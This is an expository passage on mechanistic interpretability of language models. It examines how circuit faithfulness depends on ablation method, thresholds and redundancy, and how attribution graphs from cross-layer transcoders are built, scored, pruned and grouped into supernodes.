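Many current papers report the size at only one level of accuracy. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the edges that lead a model to continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. Following Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, they took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B, and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

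The circuits clearly have an effect, since the same number of random edges scored at least 85 percentage points lower. It is less certain that Qwen's mechanism is simpler. The ranking of the models holds at 85% but may change at other thresholds, since Elimadi's two models were level at 85% and far apart at 95%. Punzo and colleagues also kept only the prompt pairs that each model handled correctly, a little under half of the total, so the four circuits cover partly different prompts.

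The size of an explanation depends on how accuracy is measured as well as how much is demanded. In the Pythia experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for the largest model kept 83–94% of the full model's accuracy, while those for the smallest kept 80–89%. By that measure, the largest model's circuits are at least as good. But their KL divergence from the full model is about twice as high, at 0.51–0.65 against 0.23–0.27 for the smallest. The share of edges in the circuits may therefore fall with model size partly because the larger model's circuits fit less closely.

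The curve relating a circuit's size to its accuracy also depends on the search method. Rai and colleagues used plain EAP to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges, about 1,600. The circuits' faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40, even on prompts with the wording used to find them. Elimadi's EAP-IG circuits reached 0.87 with 1,000 edges in a slightly different version of the model.

### How the test changes the score

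A circuit's faithfulness depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, even when the circuit itself stays the same. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%, changing one choice of method at a time.

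The original test ablated whole heads, although Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit by its edges. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. This is surprising because the edge test removes more of the model, since it also cuts non-circuit connections between circuit heads. On balance, those connections must weaken the model's preference for the right answer.

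Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating heads at every token position gave lower scores than leaving them intact at the positions where the circuit uses them. Mean ablation gave higher scores when the mean was computed over more prompts.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentages are taken. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and his co-authors took percentages first, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

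Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless. They found that the worst scores occur where the full model's response is weak, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Punzo and colleagues average percentages over prompts, but they dropped every pair on which this denominator was below 0.5, which prevents most of the problem. Small denominators explain the outliers better than the ordinary spread. In the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

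The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and his co-authors tested this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One edge in it carries only the position of each token. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with the same information from another prompt. Three search methods had appeared to fail on this model because researchers had graded them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three scored perfectly against the resample-ablation circuit.

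A poor replacement value can also make the test useless. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao first replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages over ordinary text. The circuit then lost the behaviour completely, but so did random sets of heads, because the replacement had put later layers in a state that never normally occurs. Using averages over closely matched prompts instead distinguished the circuit from random sets.

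### Backups and single ablations

Researchers call it self-repair when later layers make up for the loss of a part, as the IOI circuit's backup heads do. Self-repair makes the removed part's normal contribution look smaller in an ablation than it is.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from the IOI circuit, and the direct contribution of the eight backup heads to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so adding up single ablations would miss almost half of the joint effect.

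A backup that does nothing on a normal run looks the same as an irrelevant head, whatever a researcher measures about it in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head u twice, before and after removing a known set of heads S:

```
score(u) = effect of removing u once S is gone − effect of removing u from the intact model
```

A head whose effect stays the same scores zero, including an irrelevant head, whose effects are both zero. A dormant backup scores high. With the three name movers as S, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

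They then tested whether adding the top eight heads made the circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, and compared how far the logit difference fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.24 with the top eight heads added, and 0.50 with eight random heads added instead. A cruder ranking, which picked the heads with the largest effect after the removal, reduced the gap to 0.18. But removing its eight heads changed the model's output quite differently from removing the known backups, so a good completeness score can come from the wrong heads.

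The method also requires knowing S in advance, and the evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Elimadi applied the method to both GPT-2 versions, but only to sets of 10 to 14 heads and MLP blocks, whose faithfulness was far below 85%. It is therefore unknown whether redundancy explains why the standard model needs so many edges to get from 90% to 95%.

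### More than one minimal circuit

Redundancy also makes "minimal" ambiguous. Suppose a model has two separate routes to an answer, one with 10 edges and one with 14, and either is enough to produce it. Each route is a faithful circuit, and removing any edge from either would make it unfaithful, so both are minimal, although only the first is the smallest. An account of every route the model can use must include all 24 edges.

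*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this situation circuit non-uniqueness, or strong non-uniqueness when two faithful circuits share few edges. The paper's definition includes a tolerance for how closely a circuit must match the model. A looser tolerance admits more circuits, so the number of acceptable explanations, like their size, depends on the accuracy demanded.

Some disagreement between circuits comes from noise in the search. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task and compared the circuits found on each. They then changed how the search scores an edge. EAP-IG weights the slopes at all steps between the two prompts equally, while their version, CEAP, weights each slope by how far the edge's value moves in that step. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples as much as EAP-IG's or more. Their faithfulness was similar, with no clear improvement at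 a given size.

Differences in wording had a larger effect. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. But as with the Pythia circuits for copying, low overlap alone doesn't establish different mechanisms.

Another way to look for a second route is to run the model on only the edges outside the circuit. Wu and Barez did this for their single-question circuits, and the remaining edges scored close to random. This is evidence against a complete second route. But the remaining edges also scored close to random when the circuit was unfaithful, so a low score doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model needs.

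### When no single head matters much

In the IOI circuit, the backup heads take over only when other heads fail. Gao and Gao describe a different kind of redundancy in the in-context learning circuit, where many heads each contribute a little all the time. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base a dozen sentences labelled with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and had it label one more. Heads in the upper layers, which they call readers, find the earlier sentences of the same class and copy their label.

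They measure performance by a margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A margin of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one.

Removing the most important single head lowers the log-odds of the right label by 0.14 nats, which reduces the odds by about 13%. Removing any single reader lowers the log-odds by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowers them by 0.74 nats, which roughly halves the odds, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect. A search that tested heads one at a time and kept only those whose removal lowered the log-odds by at least 0.15 nats would return an empty circuit.

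The individual effects could add up to a loss this large, which was not true of the damage in the IOI circuit. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to the limited output of each head. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats from direct contributions needs at least seven heads. This limit is only part of the explanation. When they removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four, about half of the loss remained on one set of labels and most of it on another, so the removed heads must carry something that the other three lack.

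To test sufficiency, Gao and Gao kept a chosen set of heads at the last token position and replaced the output of all the others there. Keeping 79 heads retained about 60% of the margin. Keeping 189, or 16% of the model's 1,152 heads, did better than the intact model. Neither count covers the whole computation, because the model ran normally at earlier positions, including those where it stores the labels and the classes of the sentences. They also say they have not run the minimality test that Wang and colleagues proposed, so a smaller set might be enough.

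### Scores above 100%

The circuit of 189 heads more than doubled the margin it was supposed to explain. The margin rose from 0.55 nats in the intact model to 1.44 for symbol-like labels, and from 1.14 to 2.40 for rare-word labels.

The excess comes from omitted parts that oppose the answer, and Gao and Gao tested this directly. They identified 24 "brake" heads, which lower the logit of the most recently seen label. Removing these heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The set of 189 heads includes many of the brakes but not all of them. Removing only the later-layer heads outside the set raised the margin by 0.35 to 0.99 nats, depending on the layers and the labels.

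The brakes are also part of how the model performs the task. Readers favour recent examples, and without the brakes the model tends to output whichever label came last. A circuit that omits the brakes has a higher average margin but leaves out the model's correction for the order of the examples.

The IOI circuit's median of over 100% in the edge test probably has the same kind of cause. Small denominators can explain extreme scores on a few prompts, but they are less likely to explain why more than half of the prompts overshoot. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an even larger overshoot, a faithfulness of 3.48, in a circuit of features for one type of ambiguous sentence. Lowering the threshold for including features brought faithfulness closer to 1, but slowly and with reversals.

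Opposing parts can also make a circuit look worse than it is. Elimadi ranked edges by the absolute size of their effect, so edges that push towards the wrong name entered the circuit early. In both models, the single-edge circuit scored about −0.97. With swapped names as the baseline, even a score of 0 means a clear preference for the wrong name. Elimadi suggests that the ranking caused these negative scores and leaves a ranking by signed effect to future work. Circuits built with that ranking would probably reach 85% with fewer edges, because the edges that work against the answer would enter later.

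## Attribution graphs of single prompts

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, nearly all of which are active on every prompt. Attribution graphs are made of features instead, and each graph covers a single prompt, so it only needs the features active on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025. They applied it to an 18-layer research model, which they call 18L, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

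### Training the features

The features come from a second network, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which learns to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ is the output of the MLP block there, the CLT computes

```
a_ℓ = JumpReLU( W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ )
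ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ · a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ · a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ
```

The encoder matrix W_enc,ℓ compares the residual stream with one direction for each feature of the layer, and JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero. The resulting activations, a_ℓ, are almost all zero. The decoder matrices turn the activations of this layer and all earlier ones into ŷ_ℓ, an estimate of y_ℓ. Because a feature can write to several layers, a single feature can represent something the model repeats or amplifies from layer to layer, which makes the graphs simpler.

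Training minimises the sum of two losses:

```
L_reconstruction = Σ over layers ℓ of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²
L_sparsity = λ · Σ over all features i of tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i )
```

The reconstruction loss is the squared error of the estimates. In the sparsity loss, a_i is the activation of feature i, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the feature's full output vector per unit of activation, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Since tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, an inactive feature adds nothing and a strongly active one adds at most λ. The sparsity loss is therefore roughly λ times the number of active features.

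Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for 18L and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest 18L CLT has an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest Haiku CLT has 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

The number of active features is partly a design choice. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for the low hundreds because early experiments suggested that this range gave interpretable graphs. For Haiku, they also raised λ as the CLT grew, because the number of active features would otherwise have risen. So the difference between 88 and 235 doesn't mean that Haiku uses 2.7 times as many concepts per token.

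A different training method can also reduce the number of active features without making the CLT less accurate. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed this number in advance. For each token, their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base keeps the 360 features that write the most, wherever they are in the model's 36 layers. This CLT left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, while a JumpReLU CLT with 452 active features left 32%. However, 41% of the JumpReLU CLT's features had stopped activating, which careful tuning may prevent. In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU worked best for their CLTs on GPT-2 but needed more tuning.

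Researchers need to train a CLT only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues give estimates for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version takes about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version takes over 3,800 hours.

### The replacement model and its local version

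The replacement model substitutes the CLT's estimate for every MLP block and leaves the attention heads unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest 18L CLT, its most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. They had selected prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The figure would be different on ordinary text, which also contains easier tokens and tokens the model predicts incorrectly.

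One reason for the disagreements is that errors build up. A poor estimate at one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was trained only on inputs from the original model, so it may do worse on the altered ones.

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues need a version that gives the same answer. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt once, then make three changes to the replacement model:

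1. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. This error term is a constant.
2. They fix every head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight it gives to each position, at its value in the original run.
3. They do the same with the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which a transformer rescales the residual stream before each block.

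The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is good. Even a CLT with no active features would match, because the error terms would supply every MLP output in full. A better CLT reconstructs more of the MLP outputs and leaves less to the error terms.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it further away. The local model may therefore respond differently from the original model when a researcher changes an activation. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the two models respond alike to such changes.

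### Nodes and edges

With attention patterns and denominators fixed, the only nonlinear steps left in the local model are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is a weighted sum, and the attribution graph records the terms of these sums. It has four types of node:

- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position. In Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=", for example, one feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9.
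- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Error nodes, one for each error term. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.
- Output nodes, one for each of the most probable next tokens.

The effects of attention heads are part of this graph's edges, so the node count excludes the heads, which were the units of the IOI circuit.

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation multiplied by a linear weight:

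```
A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ over layers ℓ, from the source's layer to the last one before the target's,
         of W_dec,s→ℓ · J_ℓ · W_enc,t
```

Here W_dec,s→ℓ is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, and W_enc,t is the direction that the target responds to. J_ℓ is the linear map between them, which sums over all the routes a vector can take from the source's position to the target. At each layer, the vector can stay in the residual stream unchanged or pass through a head, which multiplies it by the fixed attention weight and the head's matrices.

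In an invented example, the source has an activation of 2, and the target is at a later token position. Each unit of the source's activation adds 0.3 to the target's input through one head and 0.2 through another. The linear weight is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the target's only other incoming edges have weights of 0.9 and −0.4, its total input is 1.5, and it is active if its threshold is below 1.5.

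A feature's incoming edges always add up to its input in this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that the edge weights of an attribution graph are exact, given the fixed attention patterns and denominators. The scores that EAP gives to edges between heads are only estimates. Because the attention patterns are fixed, an attribution graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

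Some computations need extra nodes because each feature's input is a sum. Ameisen and colleagues explain this with addition. Suppose a feature takes its input directly from two numbers and is active whenever they add up to 5. Its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active on both correct pairs, it must also be active on at least one of the wrong ones. A feature for a sum therefore needs intermediate features that respond only to certain pairs, like the one for 6 and 9.

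The basic method predates CLTs. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda started from a chosen feature and traced backwards through the earlier features that make it active. At each step, they extended the current paths in every possible way and kept the N with the highest attribution, so their choice of N limited the size of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues instead start from the full graph, add error nodes, and then remove the less important parts.

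### The size of the full graph

Very few of a CLT's features are active at any one time. With 10 million features and 20 tokens, there are 200 million possible feature nodes. At 88 active features per token, only 1,760 of them are in the graph, or fewer than one in 100,000.

The number of edges is still large. A rough calculation for a 20-token prompt in 18L gives close to a million, in line with the millions that Ameisen and colleagues report. The calculation assumes that there are ten output nodes and that the active features are spread evenly over the 20 positions and the CLT's 17 layers (18L has no MLP block in its first layer). An edge can only lead to a later layer, and to the same or a later token position, so an edge is possible from the first feature to the second in about 25% of ordered pairs.

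| Edges | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to feature | 1,760 × 1,760 × 0.247 | about 765,000 |
| Error node to feature | 340 × 1,760 × 0.247 | about 148,000 |
| Embedding to feature | 20 × 1,760 × 0.525 | about 18,000 |
| All of these nodes to the outputs | 2,120 × 10 | about 21,000 |
| Total | | about 950,000 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and real features are not spread evenly across layers. In the CLT of Zhuo and colleagues, an average of 14 features per token are active in layer 16 and fewer than one in the last layer. Many of the edges also have weights close to zero.

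For Haiku, the graph of a prompt of the same length has 4,700 feature nodes and up to 5.8 million edges between them. Doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of edges, so a 40-token prompt in 18L would have about 3 million edges between features alone.

Using features therefore doesn't make the full graph small. An attribution graph of an IOI prompt would have at least as many edges as the roughly 593,000 that Haklay and colleagues counted between heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. The advantage of an attribution graph is that a person can often say what an individual node represents, and a small part of the graph usually accounts for most of the output.

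Building the graph takes one backward pass through the model for each target node, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build only part of the graph. They start at the output, repeatedly compute the incoming edges of the most influential remaining features, and stop at a set number of features. They treat the features they haven't reached as errors.

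### Influence

A feature can matter to the output through other features even if it has no strong edge to the output itself. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure a node's influence over paths of every length. They replace all edge weights by their absolute values, then scale them so that the incoming edges of each node add up to 1. The resulting matrix A contains the share of each node's input that comes directly from each other node. Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that arrive in two steps, and so on, so the total influence is

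```
B = A + A² + A³ + …
```

The series ends after a limited number of terms because edges never lead backwards. Its closed form, (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, is quicker to compute. If the graph has several output nodes, a node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

A small invented graph shows how this works. It has one input token, two features F1 and F2, two error nodes and one output:

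- The output takes 0.6 of its input from F2, 0.2 from F1 and 0.2 from an error node.
- F2 takes 0.5 from F1, 0.25 from the input token and 0.25 from the other error node.
- F1 takes everything from the input token.

| Node | One step (A) | Two steps (A²) | Three steps (A³) | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.6 | | | 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | | 0.5 |
| Input token | | 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.65 |
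| Error node into the output | 0.2 | | | 0.2 |
| Error node into F2 | | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | | 0.15 |

F1 has a third of F2's direct effect but almost as much influence, because half of F2's input comes from F1. The influences add up to more than 1 because each path counts towards every node it passes through.

Because the shares use absolute values, negative contributions also count as positive influence. Suppose a node receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, for a total of 1. Their shares are 0.56 and 0.44, so the source that nearly cancels the other gets almost as much influence. An influence of 0.44 therefore doesn't mean that a node supplies 44% of the output's logit, or even that it supports the output.

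### The replacement score and the completeness score

Every path through the graph starts at an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at input tokens. In the small graph it is 0.65, and the two error nodes account for the other 0.35.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node that has inputs, it takes the share of the input that doesn't come from an error node, then averages these shares, weighted by influence. In the small graph, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from other sources than errors. F2 has a weight of 0.6 and a share of 0.75, and F1 has a weight of 0.5 and a share of 1:

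```
completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.75 / 2.1 = 0.83
```

The replacement score is lower because it gives no credit to a path that starts at an error node, even if the rest of the path runs through features. The completeness score gives such a path partial credit.

The difference between the scores grows with path length. In a simple chain where every node takes 10% of its input from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score falls by 10% with each step, to 0.73 after three steps and 0.48 after seven.

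In one example graph that Ameisen and colleagues publish, 18L completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph has a completeness score of 0.80, so features and tokens supply most of the input to the important nodes. But its replacement score is 0.61, which means that 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. These scores are for this one graph and are not averages.

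Both scores measure only how much of an already exact calculation runs through features. Computing them involves no ablation, so neither is comparable to the faithfulness of a circuit. The 20% loss that Ameisen and colleagues report for pruning is a loss on this kind of score. The scores also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph could score 1.0 without explaining why any head attended where it did.

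The scores also do not measure how well the replacement model imitates the original's output. Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They had expected the extra training to make error nodes less important.

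The graph scores, like faithfulness, depend on how many nodes one accepts. Lindsey and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 260 prompts and found a trade-off between a high replacement score and a low number of active features per token. This trade-off depends on the training. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, with 360 active features per token, had higher replacement and completeness scores than the JumpReLU CLT with 452.

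### Attribution graphs of open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of *circuit-tracer*, a software library for computing attribution graphs of open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research, an interpretability organisation, added the library to its website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can create graphs in a browser. Users had generated over 7,000 graphs there by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' joint report.

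The library initially supported two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The documentation for version 0.5.0, from a copy of the original code repository, lists a much wider range. For many of these models, the library offers only single-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes only to the MLP output of its own layer.

| Model | Parameters | Available transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | single-layer; CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
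| Llama-3.2 | 1B | single-layer; CLT |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | single-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | CLT |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | single-layer |

By default, *circuit-tracer* includes at most 7,500 feature nodes, plus the most probable next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. A graph with 7,500 feature nodes could have around 14 million edges between features (again by arithmetic). A prompt would reach the limit after 32 tokens at Haiku's rate of 235 active features per token, and after 85 tokens at 18L's rate of 88. For longer prompts, the number of feature nodes depends on the limit rather than on how many features are active.

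Other studies set different limits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then prunes further. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 8,192 features for Gemma-2-2B-IT and skips prompts of more than 550 characters.

He and colleagues used the size and shape of the graphs to detect mistakes in code. They had the model write short programs, computed a graph for each line, and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the line was correct. For Python, the classifier's AUROC was 0.80, which means it had an 80% probability of ranking a randomly chosen incorrect line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance would be 50%. Correct and incorrect lines differed in the number of active features, among other properties. Prompt length may explain part of this difference. Once a line violated the task,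 He and colleagues counted all later lines as incorrect too, so incorrect lines tend to come late in a program, when there are more tokens and therefore more active features.

Hanna and Ameisen used the library to study whether Qwen-3 models plan a word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" will follow it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active before the article, and they fed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero, the model got worse at predicting "an".

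They also measured how much of the influence between the prompt and the output passed through the planning features. The share was small, even when the model correctly chose "an". They attribute this to much of the influence passing through features that promote both "a" and "an" without helping to choose between them.

A circuit found with a corrupted prompt that also required an article would leave such features out. An attribution graph includes them because it explains why the model gave this token a high logit, not why it preferred one token to another. Similarly, the graph for "36+59=" includes features that represent the prompt as an arithmetic problem. Ameisen and colleagues call such features "boring" but necessary, and often omit them from their simplified diagrams. The two kinds of circuit therefore differ in size partly because they explain different things.

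Covering only one prompt also affects which features appear in the graph. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, computed an attribution graph for GPT-2 on the greater-than task, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". According to Lindsey and colleagues, some of the features were specific to this input. One was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, promoting larger numbers and suppressing smaller ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the year was, and one promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task.

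The circuit of heads and MLP blocks for this task uses the same nodes for every year. A graph for 1782 would probably contain different features from the graph for 1711, so a feature-level account of the whole task would have to be larger than either graph. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces for this reason. A graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but it doesn't directly show how the model does addition in general.

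## From the full graph to a readable diagram

The full attribution graph of a 20-token prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku has roughly 4,700 feature nodes and millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues use two stages to reduce a graph like this to a published diagram of a few labelled boxes joined by arrows. First, an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Then a person reads what is left, picks out the nodes that matter to the explanation and groups them into boxes.

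### Pruning

The algorithm prunes the nodes first and the edges second:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output and add up the influences from the top. Keep nodes as long as the running total is at most 80% of the sum over all nodes.
2. Rescale the edges between the remaining nodes so that each node's incoming edges again add up to 1, and recompute the influences.
3. Score each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence on the output.
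4. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total score.

In the small invented graph from the previous section, the influences were 0.65 for the input token, 0.6 for F2, 0.5 for F1, and 0.2 and 0.15 for the two error nodes, which add up to 2.1. The input token and F2 make up 60% of that. Adding F1 would bring the total to 83%, so the algorithm drops F1 and both error nodes. This leaves a simple chain from the token to F2 to the output, which looks complete even though F1 supplied half of F2's input and a fifth of the output's.

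To keep track of such losses, Ameisen and colleagues recompute the completeness and replacement scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. In the example, the output now gets only 0.6 of its input from nodes still in the graph, and F2 gets only 0.25:

```
completeness = (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.47
```

The score was 0.83 before pruning. Real graphs lose much less, about 20% with the default thresholds, because no single node makes up so much of the graph.

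Pruning reduces the number of edges about 500-fold, though this depends on the length of the prompt. Most of the reduction comes from removing 90% of the nodes, which would leave only about 1% of the edges. Edge pruning then removes about 80% of those. For the 20-token prompt in Haiku, these rates would leave about 470 nodes and 12,000 edges. Graphs for longer prompts keep more, so they can still have tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

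Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read, and they call these thresholds arbitrary. They show the effect of the node threshold with four published versions of one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
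| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default graph of 55 nodes is therefore well into the range where each removal causes a relatively large loss of completeness. In that graph, 30% of the input to the important nodes comes from error nodes or nodes that the algorithm removed.

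The same threshold can also leave graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the acronym graph has 27 nodes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) applied the same threshold to graphs of Gemma-2-2B and kept about 585 features per graph. The models, prompts and transcoders all differ. Patel and colleagues used single-layer transcoders, which often need a separate feature at every layer where the model repeats or amplifies something. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features with single-layer transcoders, while the CLT had Copenhagen features only in the first layer.

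Node counts can also change for reasons unrelated to features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to several behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They merged the error nodes at each token position into one, and pruned their graphs a second time after marking nodes of interest that the algorithm had to keep. Their published graphs are therefore smaller than the standard procedure would produce, and partly reflect what the researchers had already decided to look at.

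### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a graph of 55 nodes takes time to read, and many of its nodes do nearly the same thing. In another acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model has to continue with "DAG". Three features active on "Digital" respond to that word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Here it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one supernode and draw it as a single box.

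The researchers have no fixed rule for choosing supernodes. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs, or have similar edges. They prefer groups whose members promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their output vectors or connections, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

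Groups also vary in size. In the "DAG" diagram, the box for saying a word that starts with D contains six features, while the box for putting an A in second place contains one. To draw an arrow between two boxes, Ameisen and colleagues add up the edges from the sending box to each feature in the receiving box, then take a weighted average over the receiving features. A reader can't tell from the arrow whether it represents one edge or dozens.

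One reason for the many near-duplicates is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general feature for saying "during" that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the CLT got larger. A larger CLT reconstructs the model better, so improving accuracy can also increase the number of units a person has to group.

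A feature that is active at several token positions appears in the graph as a separate node at each one, even if it is only maintaining the same piece of context. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar incoming and outgoing edges each time.

Pruning can also make two graphs look less alike than they are. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same question, about the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. In their diagrams, the boxes for concepts shared by all three languages contain 27 features in total. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten survived pruning in all three graphs, so comparing the pruned graphs feature by feature would miss half of this overlap. Grouping features into boxes helps because different features in a group can stand for the same concept in each graph.

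Grouping features into boxes loses detail, because a box's label may not describe everything its members do. In the diagram for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues included in the Michael Jordan group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. It belongs there because it carries information about Jordan on this prompt, but on other prompts it would need a different label.

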